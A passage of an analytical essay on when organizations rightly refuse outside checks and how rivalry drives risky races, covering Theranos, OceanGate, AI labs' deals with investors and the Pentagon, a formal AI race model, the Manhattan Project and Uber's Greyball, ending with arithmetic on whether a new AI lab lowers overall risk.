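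A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors, and a fraudster has reason to keep inspectors out even if she doesn't believe she is superior. Theranos said it had to protect trade secrets, as many honest start-ups do. But Hunter's comparison would have shown only whether two sets of results agreed, not how the machines worked, so a company that trusted its results had little to lose from it.

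### OceanGate and the missing certificate

OceanGate, a company in Washington state, took paying customers about 3,800 meters down to the wreck of the *Titanic* in the *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fiber hull. The *Titan* imploded during a dive in June 2023, killing OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, and the four other people aboard. After a two-year investigation, the US Coast Guard concluded in August 2025 that the vessel's design and safety procedures were inadequate, as Bahgat (2025) reported in *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable*.

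Operators of deep-diving passenger submersibles normally have them certified by a classification society, an independent body that reviews the design, follows the construction and inspects the finished vessel. In March 2018 more than three dozen people from the industry signed a letter urging Rush to do the same. They warned that OceanGate's experimental approach could have consequences ranging "from minor to catastrophic". They also objected that the company promised in its marketing to meet or exceed one society's standards but apparently did not intend to follow that society's rules.

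OceanGate argued in a 2019 blog post, *Why Isn't Titan Classed?*, that most accidents at sea come from operators' mistakes, which a certificate does not prevent. It also wrote that explaining every innovation to an outside body before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation".

Part of this complaint was fair. According to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*, the investigators listed inadequate rules for vessels of novel design among the factors in the disaster. But in those same years a Florida company, Triton, obtained a certificate for a new submersible that could dive repeatedly to the deepest point in the ocean, nearly three times as deep as the *Titanic*. Its hull was titanium, which inspectors understood much better than the *Titan*'s carbon fiber. A review of the *Titan* would probably have been slower and more expensive for that reason, but the unfamiliar material also made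 a review more important. An inspector would have had obvious questions about the window too, although it was the hull that eventually failed. The Jerusalem Post reported that the *Titan* repeatedly went down to about 3,800 meters with a window rated for 650.

Because OceanGate had no certifier, its safety depended on staff speaking up. David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, wrote a critical inspection report in January 2018, and the company fired him. In February he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency that handles whistleblower cases, that he had lost his job for raising safety concerns. OceanGate then sued him, accusing him of violating a confidentiality agreement, according to CBS News. The two sides settled that year, and he dropped the complaint.

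The investigators found that OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. They also blamed the government. Someone with relevant expertise had made the 2018 complaint to OSHA five years before the implosion, but it made no difference. The Maritime Executive reported that OSHA did not properly follow up on the complaint and that the Coast Guard's board wanted the two agencies to communicate better. According to Sea Technology, the investigators also found that the legal process for protecting seafarers who report dangers was ineffective.

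In July 2022 people aboard the *Titan* heard a loud bang at the end of a dive, and the strain readings from the hull changed afterwards. OceanGate did not properly investigate and sent the *Titan* down again.

The investigators had the benefit of hindsight, but the industry letter, Lochridge's complaint and OceanGate's replies were all written years before the *Titan* was lost. In emails from 2018, Rush also told a critic that he was tired of people using safety arguments to stop innovation and that he took warnings that he would kill someone as a personal insult. Certification would also have taken time and money, which may have been reason enough for a small company to avoid it. But Rush rode in the *Titan* himself, much as the partners of Long-Term Capital Management kept their own wealth in their fund, so he probably believed what he said about it.

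### What the AI labs asked of their backers

Frontier AI labs need outside money because training large models costs far more than their founders could pay. Each of the three main labs has tried to attach conditions to that money to protect its mission.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google never announced who sat on the board. The founders then negotiated for years for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Google had turned them down.

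DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with because they had already sold their shares and the company depended on Google's money. In 2019 alone, Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In February 2025 Google dropped a company-wide pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. He may have changed his mind about national security, as many people did between 2014 and 2025, so financial dependence need not be the explanation. Still, by 2025 Google could set the policy itself, although it had to accept a condition from the founders when it bought DeepMind.

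OpenAI stayed independent but needed computers. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider. In a concession to OpenAI, Microsoft's license did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached it. On paper, a board with a duty to humanity could deny OpenAI's biggest investor access to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

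By October 2025 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, and OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure as a public benefit corporation. The two companies rewrote the concession so that an independent panel of experts had to confirm any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI, and received a stake of about 27%. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services but became freer to buy computing power elsewhere.

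The panel is arguably an improvement, since OpenAI's directors would otherwise have judged their own company's claim. The longer license is harder to reconcile with the original purpose of keeping AGI from becoming one investor's property. OpenAI also loosened its limits on customers. In January 2024 it removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. By June 2025 it had a defense contract worth up to $200 million.

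Anthropic also made concessions to investors. In July 2025 *Wired* published an internal message in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's funding round that September.

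### Anthropic's limits on the military

Amodei was less flexible with a customer. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions, and by January 2026 its terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic maintained that removing those bans "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

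Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two bans. He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, though such weapons might one day prove vital to national defense. A manufacturer is well placed to make that kind of judgment about its own product. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of any person's life. Anthropic knows what its models can do with such data, but it has no special authority as a software company over whether the government should be allowed to do this, which is a question for voters and legislators.

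On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label, barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He said its true aim was a veto over military operations.

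This is close to an accusation of exceptionalism, and some evidence supports it. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, a military commander would understandably object. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot plan with confidence if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

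There is more evidence on the other side. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the record showing that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. It did not resist inspection either, since the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. Anthropic said that operational decisions belong to the military. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the supplier had to be Anthropic.

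OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out limits that sound much like Anthropic's, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. The agreement still allowed the department to use the models for "all lawful purposes".

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
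| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | By contract only | Cloud-only access, OpenAI's own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

OpenAI had the better means of noticing a violation, but Anthropic's wording was firmer because the department could not loosen it by changing its own policy. OpenAI says its contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force at signing, but the weapons clause, as published, does not clearly do this. On March 2, OpenAI and the department added a sentence that rules out tracking Americans with commercially purchased data. Amodei had given this example four days earlier, so his objection had some effect even though his company lost its contract.

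The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department no longer claimed that Claude was riskier than any other AI model. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed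 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

Anthropic passed Sarah Kreps's test here because it kept to its purpose at a cost. The department's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than 1% of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic said it was earning in February 2026. The ban on contractors threatened much more. In court, Anthropic described possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The refusal also earned Anthropic goodwill, including a supporting brief from employees of OpenAI and Google.

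Even so, Anthropic could survive the loss of this customer. DeepMind could not leave its owner, and OpenAI had no obvious substitute for Microsoft's computers in 2019. Anthropic took money from the Gulf while admitting that it disliked the consequences. In these dealings, a lab's need for the other party seems to have predicted its firmness better than the strength of its feeling about its mission.

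### When it is right to refuse

Outsiders are sometimes wrong or ask for something dangerous. Challenger's crew might have lived if Morton-Thiokol's managers had stood by their engineers' objection to the launch when NASA, their customer, challenged it. Turning down ideas is often sensible too, because a team that tried every suggestion would finish little.

A refusal is best judged by who faces more danger as a result. Declining to do something risky is very different from doing it and not letting anyone check. If Thiokol had held firm, NASA would have launched later and had more time to study the O-rings. Anthropic's refusal left the department free to buy from someone else, as it did within hours. Theranos, by contrast, refused to let anyone check its results and kept selling them to patients. OceanGate's customers signed waivers that mentioned death, but according to The Maritime Executive's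 account of the findings, Rush persistently misrepresented the *Titan* as indestructible.

A company with a good reason to reject one inspector can suggest another, so a company that rejects every possible inspector probably objects to inspection itself. Theranos could have sent samples to a neutral hospital under a confidentiality agreement. AT&T could have proposed a certification program in 1956 instead of having one imposed on it two decades later. A frontier AI lab that worries about leaks can admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as its staff.

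It also helps if evidence could show the stated reason to be false. Amodei's claim about autonomous weapons can be tested, because researchers can measure how often a model misidentifies a target. He also offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. Rush's complaint that outside review slows innovation applied to every reviewer and every design, so no test of the *Titan* could have answered it.

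Anthropic's ban on surveillance does not fit this last test well, because it was a moral position and no experiment can show how closely a government ought to watch its citizens. The department was free to buy from another company. In November 2026, the courts were still considering whether the government could also punish Anthropic for its position.

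## Responses to rivals

An organization can turn down a partner's request, but it can't control what a rival does. Rivals also bear more directly than partners on the claim of necessity. If a rival seems careless or malicious, hurrying can feel like a duty, and spending a month on a precaution can feel like giving the wrong people an extra month.

### Why a rival is more than a competitor

*Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) defines rivalry as a relationship in which the history between two competitors makes winning matter more than the prize alone would justify. Economists often use the word more broadly, for any two firms that want the same customers. Rivalry tends to grow between competitors who are similar, compete often and finish close together, and it can be one-sided. It can also improve performance. Runners were about five seconds per kilometer faster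 when they raced against a rival, according to *The Upsides and Dark Sides of Rivalry*, a strategy+business interview with Gavin Kilduff.

Rivalry can also make people behave worse. Kilduff and his coauthors counted the penalty cards in 2,788 matches of Serie A, Italy's top soccer league, between 2002 and 2009. Referees show yellow cards for moderate offenses, such as a dangerous tackle or a faked fall, and red cards for serious ones. Matches between teams from the same city, usually the fiercest rivals, averaged 6.03 yellow cards and 0.50 red cards, compared with 4.25 and 0.33 in other matches. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for league positions, attendance and how readily each referee showed cards. However, referees may be stricter in city derbies, and they sometimes show yellow cards for minor offenses such as taking off a shirt.

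In one experiment, students at Ohio State University each believed they were playing a short game with someone from the University of Michigan, Ohio State's old football rival, or from one of two other universities of similar standing. Lying would probably raise the student's payment from 40 to 80 cents at the other player's expense. Twelve of the 24 students paired with Michigan lied, compared with five of the other 41. Dislike of the other university did not explain the difference.

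In a third study, online workers imagined selling a used machine to the owner of a competing car dealership. Of those told that the two businesses had competed closely for 20 years, 56% deceived the buyer about another offer they had received, compared with 33% of those told that the other dealership was new. Outright lies about the amount were about equally common in the two groups, at 28% and 24%. Most of the extra deception was vaguer and harder to disprove, such as calling a poor offer "very generous". From a fourth study, in which people thought of rivals in their own lives, Kilduff and colleagues concluded that rivalry raises the stakes for people's self-worth and status, which makes them focus on beating the other person and more willing to behave unethically.

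*Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) studied risk-taking separately from unethical behavior, since a gamble need not be unethical. It used records of 2,048 American professional football games. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point, which works 98.6% of the time, or try for two, which works 45.7% of the time. The average gain is similar (0.99 and 0.91 points), but the two-point attempt is much riskier. Teams tried it after an estimated 6.67% of touchdowns against traditional rivals and 4.86% against other opponents. On fourth down, a team can kick the ball away or try to keep it and risk losing it in a worse position. Teams took that risk 12.96% of the time against rivals and 12.10% against others. These differences are statistically clear only if the analysis adjusts for differences between teams and seasons in general willingness to take risks.

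A laboratory experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers recruited University of Arizona students who felt strong school spirit and strong rivalry with Arizona State. Each played a card game against an actor in a hat from either Arizona State or the University of Colorado. In each round, 30 of 32 face-down cards were worth 10 points, and turning over either of the other two wiped out the round's score. If a player plans to turn over *k* cards, the expected score is

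10*k* × (32 − *k*)(31 − *k*) / (32 × 31).

The expected score is highest, at about 47 points, when a player turns over 10 or 11 cards. The students already took too much risk against Colorado, turning over about 17 cards a round, and facing their rival, Arizona State, raised that to about 20. Under the stated rules, 17 cards would earn about 36 points and 20 would earn about 27. The students did not find out how many points the extra risk would lose them, because the researchers had rigged the rounds they counted so that the losing cards came late.

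People who identify strongly with their organization are probably the most likely to feel its rivalries as their own. But these students each played alone, for a one-dollar prize.

### A model of racing to build AI

Competitors can also take dangerous risks without having any feelings about each other, because of what each would lose by finishing second. A race here means a contest in which each party speeds up or gives up precautions because it fears that another will finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race.

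In the model, *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

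Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case a disaster has become more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

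*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More enmity makes victory more valuable. More teams lower each one's chance of winning, and a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety, *s*, depends on its margin over the runner-up, *Δ*. The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by at least *Δ*, so its chance of success would be at most *s* − *Δ*. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a large lead it can be completely safe, but with a small one it has to take great risks to stay in front.

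The table gives the chance of disaster for several combinations, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Importance of skill (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams (*n*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
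| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes a disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak than with fewer. The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know their own or everyone's. But when skill matters little and enmity is moderate, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, because a team that can see it is well ahead can take more care.

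Later models give similar results for the number of rivals and the hostility between them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a trailing country that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology before catching up.

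The result about information is less secure. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* describes two opposing effects. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete more. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that public knowledge of capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

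Armstrong and his coauthors also assumed that teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any time while safety research advances at its own pace. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing by both is no longer stable, and each firm can profitably hold back as long as the other does. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Not knowing a rival's capabilities can therefore reduce risk when teams choose only once, but increase it when restraint depends on seeing that the other side is holding back.

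People may not calculate in either of these ways. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 300 people raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but carried a growing chance of a setback at the end. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when that chance could reach 90% as when it could reach only 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose it when their opponent had just done so or when they had fallen behind. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the evidence is tentative. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment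 resembles a commercial gamble more than a shared disaster.

### The atomic bomb project

In all these models the rival really is racing. American scientists twice hurried to beat an opponent who was not.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Fear of a German bomb later drew many refugee physicists into the Manhattan Project, the American program to build one first. In June 1942, Germany's leaders decided against an all-out effort, partly because it would take too long to affect the war. The Americans did not know this, and that September General Leslie Groves took charge of their project and obtained the highest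 wartime priority for materials.

British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). They seem to have made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they heard. In late 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found that the German program had made almost no progress. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, writes that this made no difference to the American bomb project because it had acquired its own momentum. Officials also had to justify its enormous cost. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism".

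Some officials had been considering a target other than Germany since at least May 1943, when a meeting of the committee overseeing the project generally favored dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. This was partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani calls the evidence fragmentary, and nobody at that meeting could have known when a bomb would be ready. But Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, was amazed when he heard about it half a century later. He had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

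Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain in early 1944, had joined only to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. That March, he later wrote, Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

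In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled that the scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project most often told him they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives, or feared that leaving would harm their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that this story is a little too perfect. Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that the British partly pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and a dispute over French scientists gave the head of the British mission a reason to remove everyone who was not British. Brown also notes that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would work on Britain's bomb. His stated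 reason may still be true, but his departure is weaker evidence of what a conscientious scientist would do on hearing the news.

Finishing the bomb was not necessarily a mistake, because the United States was still at war with Japan. But many scientists had joined only to build the bomb before Germany did, and defeating Japan was a different purpose. Groves told them as little as possible about how the government might use their work, so they had little chance to consider whether the new purpose was good enough.

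### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In November a panel advising President Eisenhower warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling dangerously behind. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, possibly enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

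In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg describes his time as a young analyst at RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the Air Force. He says his colleagues believed they were literally working to save the world, and that they understood the danger better than generals, Congress or the president. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer. He and another analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect the money. RAND's staff were claiming exceptional importance and ability, and their access to secret intelligence must have made both claims very convincing.

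By Ellsberg's account, new intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 not to build large numbers of their first model. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories produced missiles like sausages. The United States had meanwhile sped up its own missile program, which gave the Soviets a reason to build more.

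### When a sprint is reasonable

Preparing for an attack that never comes can be reasonable. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a rival is racing, that its victory would do harm *L*, and that a sprint would prevent this but do harm *C*. The sprint is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *C*. If a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been 50 times as bad as the harm done by building them first, any chance of a German project above 2% was enough. In 1939 Germany had excellent physicists and had just discovered fission, so the chance looked much higher. Einstein came to regret his letter to Roosevelt, but sending it was reasonable given what he knew.

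Both *p* and *C* can change, however. The probability should have fallen sharply when the Alsos mission reported its findings, and satellites could check how many missiles the Soviets had. A sprint can also start a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, helped by secrets its spies had stolen from the Manhattan Project. The harm from a sprint should therefore include whatever the other side builds in response.

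Some races have been real, such as the competition between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War. Governments can also underestimate a rival. Many American officials expected the first Soviet atomic test to come years later than it did. Two famous false alarms do not show how often such alarms are false, just as a study of failed companies cannot show how often proud companies fail.

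### Uber, Lyft and the regulators

Uber was in a real race with a competitor in its early years. It began in San Francisco by letting people summon licensed limousines with a phone. In 2012 Lyft, a competitor in the same city, began offering cheaper rides with ordinary people driving their own cars, although it was unclear whether the law allowed this. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wrote in an April 2013 policy paper that his company had held back because drivers might face fines, but would now offer such rides wherever regulators tacitly allowed them. He took the legal risk only after a rival had done so, much as players in the race experiment tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move.

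The contest between Uber and Lyft then became dirtier. In August 2014 Lyft told CNN that Uber employees had ordered and canceled 5,560 of its rides. Uber denied this and accused Lyft's staff and drivers of canceling 12,900 of Uber's. The same month, The Verge reported that Uber was giving contractors spare phones and credit cards so they could take Lyft rides and recruit the drivers. In April 2017 The Information reported that an Uber program called Hell had used fake Lyft accounts from 2014 to early 2016 to track Lyft's drivers and find out which of them also drove for Uber.

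Uber also deceived officials. The New York Times reported in March 2017 that the company had used software called Greyball to identify people who might be inspectors, partly by noticing who often opened the app near government offices. Uber then showed them imaginary cars or canceled their rides. In Portland, Oregon, where Uber had started without permission in December 2014, this kept enforcement officers from catching drivers. Uber first defended the program as protection against people who broke its terms of service, but within days it promised to stop using it against regulators. Kalanick resigned in June 2017 under pressure from investors, after scandals that also included sexual harassment at the company.

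Uber described its mission as making transportation as reliable as running water, everywhere and for everyone. Kalanick told a conference in 2014 that Uber was in a political campaign against an opponent "named Taxi", which he also insulted. He had a point about some of the rules, such as New York's strict limit on the number of taxis, which protected their owners more than their passengers. Someone who believed that such rules harmed the public could feel justified in breaking them, but that does not justify hiding from the officials who check whether drivers are safe and insured.

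Competition explains what Uber did to Lyft better than the mission does. Lyft also gave people cheap and reliable rides, so a company that cared only about transportation should have been fairly content to see it grow. In a competition for customers, however, a small lead can become very large, because riders prefer the service with more drivers and drivers prefer the one with more riders. The kind of rivalry Kilduff describes may have contributed, since the two companies were similar, shared a home city and fought over the same drivers. But special animosity toward Lyft is less likely to be the main reason, because Uber's New York staff also ordered and canceled more than a hundred rides from a different competitor, Gett, in January 2014. Uber also appears to have been willing to give up a market for the right price. In 2016 it sold its business in China, where it was losing about a billion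 dollars a year, to its competitor Didi in return for a stake in the company.

### Three mistakes about a race

People can think they are in a race when nobody else is competing, as American officials did about missiles in the late 1950s. The best remedy is to find out what the other side is building, which usually takes far fewer resources than racing. The other side's statements are poor evidence because a rival may benefit from seeming to be ahead, as Khrushchev did and a company raising money might.

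Misjudging a rival's intentions is a different mistake, and photographs of factories do less to correct it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, partly because its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, which might have convinced them otherwise.

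*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such distrust between two firms. Each would stop if the other did, but neither is sure that the other is rational enough to stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. Faster news about the rival does not always help, because at intermediate levels of trust each firm may wait to see the other stop first, and so neither stops. AI labs also have to judge whether their rivals would stop if they did.

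Failing to notice that a race has ended is harder to correct with better intelligence. The Alsos mission correctly concluded that Germany was not close to a bomb months before the first atomic test, but by then the project's leaders and most of its scientists had other reasons to continue. It would help to write down at the start what evidence would remove the reason for hurrying, and to tell staff when that evidence arrives. Rotblat had joined because Germany might get the bomb first, so he knew what evidence would remove his reason for staying.

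## Why AI labs say they must stay at the frontier

Founders of AI labs have given a reason much like Rotblat's for joining the bomb project, except that they feared rival companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The two men and several researchers announced OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

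In 2017, OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told their co-founder Elon Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They wrote that, for the same reason, OpenAI should not have a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. People who are sure of their organization's goodness seldom suspect one of its leaders of what they fear from a rival, as Brockman and Sutskever were willing to do.

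OpenAI's 2018 Charter argued that the company had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI also promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise suggests that OpenAI did not consider itself indispensable, but OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and there is no public sign that it has ever found one.

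Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that the worst safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need such systems to study and solve them. It wrote that it had trained the first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, and that it offered Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

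In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that staying at the frontier lets Anthropic influence other companies. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they must match its responsible practices to hire the same people. He does not use the term to mean a race to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one.

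### The argument at its strongest

Suppose that many companies and governments can build powerful AI and that none of them can stop the others. If a careful company stays out, someone else will still build it. If the danger depends heavily on how people train, test and guard these systems, it matters a great deal who does the work. A careful company at the front can study the most capable models, show competitors that precautions are practical and advise governments from experience. It can also use its lead to work on safety when safety matters most. Someone who accepts all this and still refuses to take part may be putting their own moral comfort ahead of other people's safety.

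The argument has three premises:

- Inevitability: powerful AI is coming whether or not this company builds it.
- Relative safety: the company would build it more safely than whoever would otherwise lead.
- Influence: only a company at or near the front can change what the others do.

The premises of relative safety and influence together amount to the claim that the lab is necessary. A lab could accept all three premises and still want strict regulation, as Amodei does, because none of them implies that it should be exempt from ordinary rules.

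It was reasonable to guess in 2015 that powerful AI was inevitable, and the guess looks stronger now that several companies and countries have capable models. But calling it inevitable confuses whether it will arrive with when. A company may be unable to prevent powerful AI and still bring it forward by a year or two, which would be harmful if safety research needs that time. Amodei and Altman both now say that the industry should slow down, so they evidently believe that it can choose its speed.

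### How much safer a company has to be

Nobody knows the true risks, but invented numbers show what the argument requires. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if a rival leads and 10% if the new company leads, and that joining gives the new company a 40% chance of leading. If joining changed nothing else, the risk would be

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%,

instead of 20%. But another well-funded competitor also makes everyone hurry. If that multiplies every lab's risk by 1 + *x*, joining helps only as long as 16% × (1 + *x*) is less than 20%. So *x* has to be below 25%.

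Founders may also overrate their own caution. If the true risk under the new company's leadership is 16% instead of 10%, the overall risk before any hurrying is 18.4%, and the margin shrinks to about 9%. In general, if *q* is the company's chance of leading and *d* is the proportion by which it is safer than its rival, the break-even increase is

*qd*/(1 − *qd*).

A company that is 20% safer than its rival and has a 20% chance of leading does more harm than good if it raises everyone's risk by more than about 4%.

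The calculation changes if the company also makes its rivals more careful. In the last three rows of the table, the company's example lowers the risk under a rival from 20% to 17%.

| Chance that the company leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if a rival leads | Overall risk before any hurrying | Break-even increase in everyone's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 40% | 16% | 20% | 18.4% | 9% |
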